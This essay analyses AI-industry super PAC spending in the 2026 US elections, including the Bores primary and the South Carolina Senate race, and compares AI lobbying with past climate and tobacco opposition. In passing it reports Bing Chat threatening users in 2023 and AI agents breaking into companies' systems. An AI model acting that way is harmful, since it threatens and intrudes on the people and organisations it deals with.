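In late 2025, Leading the Future named Alex Bores its first target. Bores, a New York assemblyman who had helped write the state's RAISE Act, was seeking the Democratic nomination for a safe House seat in Manhattan. An early advertisement against him claimed that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules".

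Think Big spent a little over $8 million against Bores. Estimates of the money supporting him vary more. HR NEWS, using totals from federal filings, gives $13.2 million for Public First's network, while Sataua gives about $15 million. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives $19 million, but that figure covers every super PAC that favours AI safety. By every estimate, AI money supporting Bores considerably exceeded the amount spent against him. Outside groups of all kinds spent more than $40 million, which made this the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

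Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, on 23 June. With 85% of the votes counted, Lasher had 39.1% and Bores had 35%. Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, was a distant third.

The simplest explanation is that $8 million of hostile advertising lost Bores the election, and in a race that close it might well have lost him four points. But Lasher was already the favourite and might have won without any AI money in the race. Governor Kathy Hochul, the retiring congressman Jerry Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had all endorsed him, and Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting him.

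Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argued that the attack helped Bores, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. Calvin said that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash then carried him close to victory. The attack did give Bores national attention and a villain to run against. But he also benefited from at least $13 million in friendly advertising, and candidates often start in single digits when few voters have heard of them, so it is unclear how much of his rise in the polls came from the backlash.

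The election was also a poor test of what voters thought about AI. Leading the Future had stopped the RAISE Act's author from winning, but Lasher, who won the seat, had co-sponsored the bill and supported a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he said he would not take his cues from either of the "two big AI companies".

The $8 million might still be worth it to the donors as a warning to other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the trade association Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that legislators who lead a campaign for regulation without the industry's input can expect an attack. Public First wants those legislators to expect help. A cautious legislator might notice that Bores, who wrote the bill, became a target, while Lasher, who only co-sponsored it, did not. The attack would have an effect beyond the election if that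 legislator then decided to support AI bills but not write any.

### Counting wins in November

By November both networks could claim some success. The figures in this table come from different counts, so they should not be added together.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Total for the 2026 elections | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
| Congressional primaries | $27.4m | About $23m |
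| General election for Congress | About $10m | $1.1m by 26 October |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

The totals in the first row, from the Bloomberg report, suggest that Public First spent more, but the next two rows suggest the opposite. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* gives Leading the Future's primary spending as $27.38 million, and Sledge found that the two networks together spent $50.7 million on primaries, which leaves about $23 million for Public First. On congressional races alone, Leading the Future spent about $37 million and Public First about $24 million.

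Leading the Future's larger total may include overheads and state races. Its main committee alone had disbursed $52.16 million by 14 October, including transfers to other committees. Public First's $63 million is harder to explain. If Anthropic's $40 million could not go to elections, the group had only about $40 million from other donors, plus a few million that its super PACs raised themselves. Either it raised much more later in the year, or its total includes work that the law does not count as election spending. The group also gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, which accounts for only a small part of the gap.

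The federal records behind these figures end before the election. The super PACs must disclose transactions from 15 October to 23 November in their post-election reports, which are due on 3 December.

Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 are about what one would expect if its money had made no difference. Suppose a network backs 40 favourites in seats where the favourite wins 97% of the time, and eight candidates in toss-up races. On average, about 39 of the first group and four of the second would win, for a total of 43 out of 48, even if the network's advertisements changed no votes. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports WIRED's finding that most of Leading the Future's general-election money went to safe seats.

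White's *Election results* tracked AI and crypto super PACs together and found that they got the result they wanted in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but that only 72% of their money was spent on the winning side. The groups won many races where they spent little and lost some where they spent heavily, as Public First did on Bores.

Leading the Future did even worse in the competitive races. American Mission spent $590,428 on Aaron Flint in Montana and more than $500,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, both Republicans who lost. With the $4.8 million that American Mission and Building the Future spent in South Carolina, spending on these losing candidates came to about $5.9 million. The Florida Democrat Jared Moskowitz won with about $260,000 from Think Big, or $310,000 by another count. About 95% of the network's spending in these four races was on losing candidates.

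Moskowitz defeated Scott Singer, a Republican whom Public First had supported with $857,426. Leading the Future, which was on the winning side, had spent much less. Public First did better with Democrats. It spent more than $1.6 million helping Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina survive a close primary, and it supported Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Wiener and Rutinel both won House seats. The Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million each against Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Both lost, though two races are too few to mean much.

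All these results also reflect a very good year for Democrats. A network that supported Republicans in close races was bound to lose many of them, and one that supported Democrats could have won without any skill at campaigning.

### The South Carolina Senate race

The AI industry spent more supporting Senator Darline Graham, a Republican, than any other candidate in a competitive general election. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". Graham lost by 46.7% to 51.1% in a state that Trump had won by 18 points in 2024.

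News reports give at least three totals for the industry's spending on Graham. Tech Influence Watch's count is the highest, at $4,801,981 for American Mission and Building the Future together. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* repeats WIRED's figure of over $2 million for American Mission alone. If both are right, Building the Future spent somewhat less than $2.8 million. Miller and colleagues say Building the Future spent the whole $4.8 million through "two campaign arms", but this is probably the same money under one committee's name.

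The best figure for the two committees together is $4.8 million, because Tech Influence Watch gives an exact sum and names the committees it covers. Bloomberg reports more than $4.1 million from Leading the Future, which is too high for American Mission alone and too low for the two committees together. Bloomberg's figure may date from before the last advertisements appeared in the filings, or it may include only part of Building the Future's spending.

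The industry's money could have hurt Graham by confirming what Andrews said about her. But The Nation's *8 Takeaways from Progressives' Biggest Night in a Generation* reports that Democrats also won Senate seats from Republicans in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, all states that Trump had carried by double digits. A swing that large could have defeated Graham even if data centres had not been an issue. Building the Future also entered the race only in the last weeks, partly because Graham was already in trouble.

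### Why the networks held back

Both networks spent far less in the general election than in the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Leading the Future had put $7.4 million into general-election races by 26 October, and HR NEWS reports that 31% of that, about $2.3 million, went to competitive ones. Its network had $34 million on hand and could have spent more. After the election it still had just over $20 million.

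Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. That may explain some of the caution, since an advertisement from an AI super PAC could give the opposing candidate an issue to campaign on. UA.News reported a different explanation from Leading the Future, which considered primaries the better investment because advertising there could make candidates known and influence their views on AI.

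This strategy makes sense for a group that wants allies in both parties. In a safe seat, the primary usually decides who goes to Congress, and fewer people vote in it, so a million dollars has more effect. A close general election can decide which party controls the chamber, and spending heavily on one side will anger the other. By early June, Leading the Future's three largest beneficiaries were all Democrats running in House primaries, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*. But the strategy doesn't explain why the network risked millions on one Republican in South Carolina.

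The network was also losing donors. Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million in September after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores. In mid-October Ron Conway, the super PAC's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesman that he would not give to it again. Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats. That month Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

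These departures hurt the network's claim to be bipartisan more than its immediate ability to spend, since it finished the year with money left over. They also made its threat for 2028 less credible, because legislators have less reason to fear a super PAC that has $20 million and has lost its second-largest source of money than one that has $140 million.

### What voters thought about AI

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Daily Caller News Foundation cites exit polling in which 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their vote. Stan reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election day.

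A few months earlier, AI had seemed much less important to voters. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, it ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other. Public concern probably grew between the two surveys, after AI agents had broken into companies' systems and more towns had fought over data centres. But the questions also differed. Voters can call a subject a major factor without comparing it with other issues, but many will put it low on the list if they have to rank it against health care, prices and crime.

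The 56% figure also combines AI with data centres. Someone who worries about their electricity bill or the local water supply may want to stop a data centre without having any view on safety tests for advanced models. The ballot measures are strong evidence of opposition to data centres, but much weaker evidence that voters will punish a senator at the next election for voting against an AI safety law.

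### Influence in a Senate that needs 60 votes

These results may mean that the industry's money failed because the public was against it. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would fear voters on this issue much more than pro-AI spending. Donalds took the donors' help and then disagreed with them. McAdams, one of Leading the Future's main beneficiaries, also called for federal "guardrails" after he won, though that word is vague enough to fit a very light law.

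Other observers think the money will pay off later, when Congress writes laws. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which works to reduce money's influence in politics, said in WUWM's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that spending like this helps shape "who is at the table". A donor can benefit without controlling a legislator's vote. It may be enough that the legislator meets the industry's lobbyists before agreeing to a bill, or asks for a weaker audit requirement.

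A bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so this kind of influence helps opponents of a law more than its supporters, who will need up to four Republicans even if every Democrat votes with them. After the election, Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, cited the 60-vote rule and told supporters of regulation to seek a broad coalition.

However, Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law overriding state AI laws, would also need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if all 44 Republicans supported it, the network would need 16 Democrats, along with a majority in the Democratic-controlled House. If its money only makes senators cautious, Congress will pass nothing and the laws in California and New York will stay in force, an outcome more acceptable to Public First than to Leading the Future.

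It is also hard to show that the money made any member more cautious. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat, received nearly $600,000 in support from Think Big and later stressed the need to preserve American innovation. But Leading the Future chooses candidates it expects to be sympathetic. Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, had introduced a bill to promote AI innovation the year before Think Big spent almost $1 million on him. A fair comparison with members the network ignored will have to wait for a vote on an AI bill.

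For now, Trump's opposition is a bigger obstacle to AI regulation than anything the super PACs have achieved with their spending. Their donors may have influenced him too, but by other routes. Miller and colleagues report that Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million over the cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, both mainly to Republicans. Leading the Future received half of the Brockmans' money and less than half of Andreessen and Horowitz's. If the rest helped persuade the White House to listen to these donors, a count of spending by AI super PACs would miss that influence.

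## Climate and AI opposition compared on the same measures

Leading the Future spent at least $54 million on the 2026 elections, while the groups in Brulle's 2021 study spent about $36 million a year on climate. These figures don't show which industry spends more, because the first covers election campaigns and the second covers think tanks' reports. A fair comparison would match Leading the Future's spending with what fossil fuel companies spent on elections, and the climate groups' spending with what technology companies give to think tanks.

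### Lobbying, elections and grants

| Measure | Climate | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying on the issue, all sides, peak year | $362m (2009) | |
| Federal lobbying on all subjects | $175m by the oil and gas industry (2009) | About $67m by six technology companies (2026, projected) |
| Independent spending on federal elections | $73m by three business and conservative groups, $7m by three environmental groups (2010) | About $37m by Leading the Future, about $24m by Public First (2026) |
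| Foundation grants to opponents of regulation, for all their work | $166m a year (2003–2018) | |
| Opponents' non-profit spending on the issue itself | $36m a year (2003–2018) | |
| Foundation grants for climate and energy work, or for AI safety | $123m a year (2008–2010) | |

The AI column has gaps because nobody seems to have published the counts. To measure lobbying on AI, someone would have to search the federal lobbying reports for AI terms, as Brulle did for climate. There is no agreed list of the opponents' non-profits, and their tax returns for 2026 are not due until May 2027. Grants for AI safety would be easier to count, since Coefficient Giving publishes most of its own, but a total would also have to include other foundations' grants. The climate figures are older than the AI ones, and prices have risen by about half since 2009, so the climate sums would be larger in today's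 dollars.

The $67 million lobbying figure is a projection that has six companies spending at the same rate until December. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* reports that Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026. Adding its first-half figures to the third-quarter figures in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $3.75 million for OpenAI and $5.64 million for Anthropic. Nvidia spent $6.04 million in those nine months. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

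At that rate the six companies will spend well under half of what the oil and gas industry spent in 2009. But the oil and gas figure covers a whole industry, while the AI figure leaves out investors, trade associations and smaller firms. Anthropic's lobbying also covered children's online safety, chip exports and a bill to make data-centre companies pay electricity costs that households now bear.

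Infobae also cites a third-quarter lobbying total of $7.5 million for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, but the companies' own reports add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to the companies' different accounting methods, but those would not change the sum of the three reported figures. The watchdog may have added fees that outside lobbying firms reported separately.

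Election spending was much more evenly matched over AI than over climate. The three opposing groups outspent the environmental groups by 10 to 1 in 2010, while Leading the Future outspent Public First by about 1.5 to 1 on congressional races. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted in Infobae, is therefore wrong about elections when he says that all the money is on the side of no regulation. Even in lobbying, Anthropic, which has backed some AI safety laws, outspent OpenAI. The election totals are also a poor guide to what a typical legislator faced, because 42% of the two networks' primary spending went to the Bores race, by Sledge's count.

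The election row leaves out Elon Musk, who spent more than $445 million in 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Musk runs an AI company, but he had many other reasons to spend the money. If he meant even a tenth of it to protect his company, that would be more than $44.5 million, which exceeds what Leading the Future spent on Congress.

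### What the opponents dispute, and who the experts are

Climate opponents often disputed a finding that scientists could test. McCright and Dunlap found attacks on the evidence for warming in 71% of the think-tank documents they sampled. According to UA.News, a key dispute between the AI networks is whether Congress or the states should write the rules. A donor to Leading the Future can therefore say he favours regulation while opposing California's rules.

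The contrast is one of degree. The Global Climate Coalition objected to the form of a treaty when it demanded that developing countries cut emissions, and some opponents of AI laws call the risk unproven. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, who wrote in 2024 that discussion of AI's added risks still relied on "research questions and hypotheticals".

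Expert opinion is also much less settled on AI than on climate. By 1995 the IPCC had found a human influence on the climate, and governments endorsed its report. No comparable body has reached a similar conclusion about catastrophe from AI, and prominent researchers took both sides on SB 1047. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of such a catastrophe is not meaningful because there are no past data. The disasters that AI safety laws address have not happened, whereas climate scientists can check their forecasts against a century of temperature records.

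Independent expertise was also more developed when opposition to climate policy began than when opposition to AI regulation did. Scientists in universities and government laboratories had studied warming for decades before the coalition formed in 1989, and a senator in 1990 could ask NASA about the climate. In 2023 AI safety was still a small field, and companies that the laws would regulate held much of the knowledge. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organisations with the most papers that year at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. A senator who wanted to know about an unreleased model in 2024 usually had to ask its developer.

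### Donors, parties, companies and voters

Donors to the AI super PACs are easier to identify than donors to the climate-sceptical think tanks, mostly because the law treats super PACs and charities differently. The difference nearly disappears among non-profits, because the main advocacy groups on both sides of the AI dispute also rely heavily on undisclosed money. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) fairly says that the side calling for tougher rules has "its own transparency problem".

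AI regulation does not yet divide the parties as climate policy does. No Republican in Congress voted for the 2022 climate law, whereas Republican governors helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws. But environmental votes in Congress were also much less partisan in 1990, a year after the coalition began, than they later became. NDTV Profit reports that dozens of Democrats won in November after campaigning against technology companies, so AI regulation could become more partisan too.

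The companies' stakes differ more. Srivastav and Rafaty (2022), in *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism*, explain climate obstruction as resistance by industries that lose from a transition. A strict enough carbon limit would put a coal company out of business, but an AI developer can publish a safety plan and keep selling its models. The developer therefore has less reason to oppose regulation outright and more reason to bargain over its terms. Industries that may lose from a transition to AI could end up wanting more regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists education, health care, finance, law and the media among those whose interests AI may threaten.

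Both industries split, but the split extended to election money more clearly in AI. NDTV Profit describes the election-spending networks on both sides of the AI split as promoters of AI that depend largely on technology money. In the climate fight, some companies lobbied alongside environmental groups, but much of those groups' money came from foundations.

Voters' concern about warming and AI is hard to compare, because pollsters asked how much people worried about warming but asked whether AI would do more harm than good. Someone can expect harm from AI without worrying about it much. Electricity prices allow a better comparison. Opponents of cap and trade warned that it would raise energy costs, and that worry helped fossil fuel companies. The same worry now hurts technology companies, as HR NEWS links the anger at data centres more to electric bills than to abstract fears about AI.

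### The comparison with tobacco and oil

Casper and colleagues argue that calls for more evidence on AI resemble a tactic companies used for decades, when they delayed regulation by stressing uncertainty about tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate. They quote three statements with the subject blacked out and ask readers to guess which one is about AI. One is a cancer doctor's 1965 statement to Congress about tobacco. The one about AI comes from the 2024 letter against SB 1047 by Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress. The third is from 1990, when Fred Singer called the science of warming "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

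The similarity between the statements proves little, because the same sentence can be false about warming and true about AI. The case against the Global Climate Coalition is stronger because its own scientists had told it that the contrarians were wrong. No comparable memo from an opponent of AI regulation seems to have become public. The closest example may be Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research, which Reuters reported and Abdalla and Abdalla cite. That instruction concerned the wording of papers, not the case against a law.

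Casper and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that AI companies control the evidence. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company worked on the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues complain that technology companies restrict access to the data that policymakers need. Oil companies could dispute measurements of the atmosphere but could not stop others from making them. A legislature that waits for evidence only AI companies hold may wait indefinitely. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first AI rules to help governments find and study risks, and the incident reports that SB 53 requires are a modest start.

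They add that a good record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine flights before it was destroyed during launch in 1986. A craft with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight still has a 39% chance of nine successes in a row.

They also object to undisclosed interests. Five of the 17 researchers who wrote a 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company ties that it did not mention, including one who was Meta's vice-president for AI research. The article later acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but still did not identify those affiliations. Readers could have looked these jobs up, so this was hardly a secret campaign, but a busy legislator would not have known to check.

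Birhane and colleagues compare tactics, and their review of earlier research lists legal preemption among those used by the tobacco industry. This weakens the defence that AI companies dispute only the form of regulation, because an industry can use a weak national law to override stronger state ones. Much of the rest of their comparison is less informative because it records arguments that most regulated industries make, sometimes correctly. The most common justification in their 100 news articles, appearing in 16, was that regulation stifles innovation, and 15 included complaints about red tape.

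Tech Policy Press' *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma and Oil Tactics* more broadly accuses large technology companies of lobbying against oversight and suppressing independent research. They include many of the companies now fighting over AI laws. But a record of suppressing research on social media does not show that a company is wrong about a particular AI bill.

### Objections and replies

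Kayser-Bril (2026), a critic of the AI companies, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that the comparison with tobacco is wrong because AI companies use the opposite strategy. Cigarette executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research. He argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which distracts politicians from discrimination and deepfakes and makes the companies look like the only ones who can control their products. He notes that even the nuclear industry always played down its risks.

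He is right that companies seldom advertise the danger of their own products, but he has no document showing why AI companies do. If they were trying to avoid regulation, the strategy backfired, because fear of catastrophe became the basis for SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He also reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in court in March 2026 that the evidence of addictive design was too weak, so technology companies still use the older defence of disputing the evidence.

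A stronger objection to the comparison is that AI risk lacks a scientific consensus. Supporters of regulation can reply that even a small risk may justify a cheap precaution. If a model has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of damage, the expected loss is $5 million, and a $1 million safety plan that halves the risk saves $2.5 million on average. The sceptics' best answer is that nobody can defend the 1% figure. At 0.1%, the same plan saves only $250,000, which is less than it costs. The sceptics' argument works better against costly rules, such as a ban on releasing a model, than against a duty to publish tests that a company already runs.

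Another objection is that safety advocates have rich backers too, including Anthropic and Dustin Moskovitz. Even Birhane's laboratory receives money from the MacArthur Foundation, which also funded climate advocacy. The advocates can fairly reply that foundation money did not make climate science wrong, but climate groups could cite a large body of research that governments had funded for their own reasons. In AI, Open Philanthropy funded both a sponsor of SB 1047 and policy research at RAND, so legislators have fewer independent people to ask.

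Critics warn that regulation could protect the largest companies. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) restates the economist George Stigler's theory that industries tend to capture their regulators, and argues that AI is especially exposed because companies know more than officials do. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that professions threatened by AI could capture a central regulator. The worry is reasonable, but it also applies to climate policy, where some utilities stood to gain from a carbon price.

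Supporters of AI laws can answer that California and New York exempted smaller developers from the main duties in their laws. The critics' best reply is that large developers will still have the most say in what counts as an adequate safety plan, and that a growing company will eventually cross the revenue threshold for those duties. *Law Proofing the Future* does not conclude that all regulation is futile, and an industry can also use its influence to keep rules weak.

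### A study of AI money by Brulle's method

A researcher could fill several gaps in the AI column by adapting the method Brulle's team used. She would need a list of groups, chosen by a rule that she should set before looking at anyone's donors. For example, she could include every American charity or advocacy group that, between 2023 and 2026, publicly opposed a named AI safety law or asked Congress to override such laws without imposing equivalent federal duties. She could find candidates in hearing records, joint letters and conservative networks.

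A group that had published on both sides would need its own category, or it would cause the same problem that the American Enterprise Institute caused in the climate studies. The researcher should also study the groups that supported AI safety laws in the same way, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the opponents' funding was unusual. Two people should classify each group separately. In Birhane's study, readers chose from 27 mechanisms and at first had none in common for 35 of the 100 articles, but a yes-or-no question about a named bill should be easier to agree on.

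She would next need the tax returns, the last of which for 2026 may not arrive until November 2027. To identify donors, she would have to search the returns of foundations and donor-advised funds for grants, then subtract transfers between groups on her list. In spring 2021, Brulle's team published its data for the years up to 2018. At the same pace, a study of 2026 would appear in spring 2029. She should save the groups' web pages now, though, because organisations delete and redesign them.

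A researcher would then estimate each group's spending on AI by multiplying its total spending by the share of its documents that are mainly about AI. In the Climate Social Science Network paper, the fifth of groups that spent the most devoted an average of 8.3% of their documents to climate and energy, and the middle fifth devoted 17%. For an invented think tank that spends $10 million in 2026, the method would assign $830,000 to AI if 8.3% of its documents were mainly about AI, and $1.7 million if 17% were.

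Many of those 170 documents might be about chatbots in schools or the price of electricity. If only 50 oppose an AI safety law, the estimate falls to $500,000. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 documents are studies that take 20 working days each and the other 900 are blog posts that take one day each, for a total of 2,900 days. If 12 of the 50 documents are studies, the 50 take 278 days, or 9.6% of the total, which raises the estimate to about $960,000.

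Advertising could change the result far more. If $4 million of Prairie's budget paid for a few video advertisements against state AI laws, a count of documents would leave out nearly all of that spending. The researcher would have to count the $4 million separately and apply the 5% share of documents to the remaining $6 million.

| How she counts | Estimate for Prairie |
|---|---|
| Whole budget | $10m |
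| Documents mainly about AI | $1.7m |
| Documents that oppose an AI safety law | $500,000 |
| The same documents, weighted by working days | $960,000 |
| The same documents unweighted, with $4m of advertising counted separately | $4.3m |

This is a serious problem in the AI case, because Build American AI works mainly through advertising. A group's tax return reports its advertising spending but doesn't divide it by subject, so the researcher would also need archives of online advertisements or records from broadcasters.

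She still could not say which donors paid for the work on AI. If Prairie raised $10 million and foundations supplied the same share as they did for the climate groups, she could trace about $2.6 million to them. If one foundation had given $1 million of this, she might assign 5%, or $50,000, to opposing AI laws, but the foundation may have meant the whole grant for work on schools. Brulle's team would not attribute a grant to climate unless that purpose was recorded, and most of the records contained no useful information about purpose.
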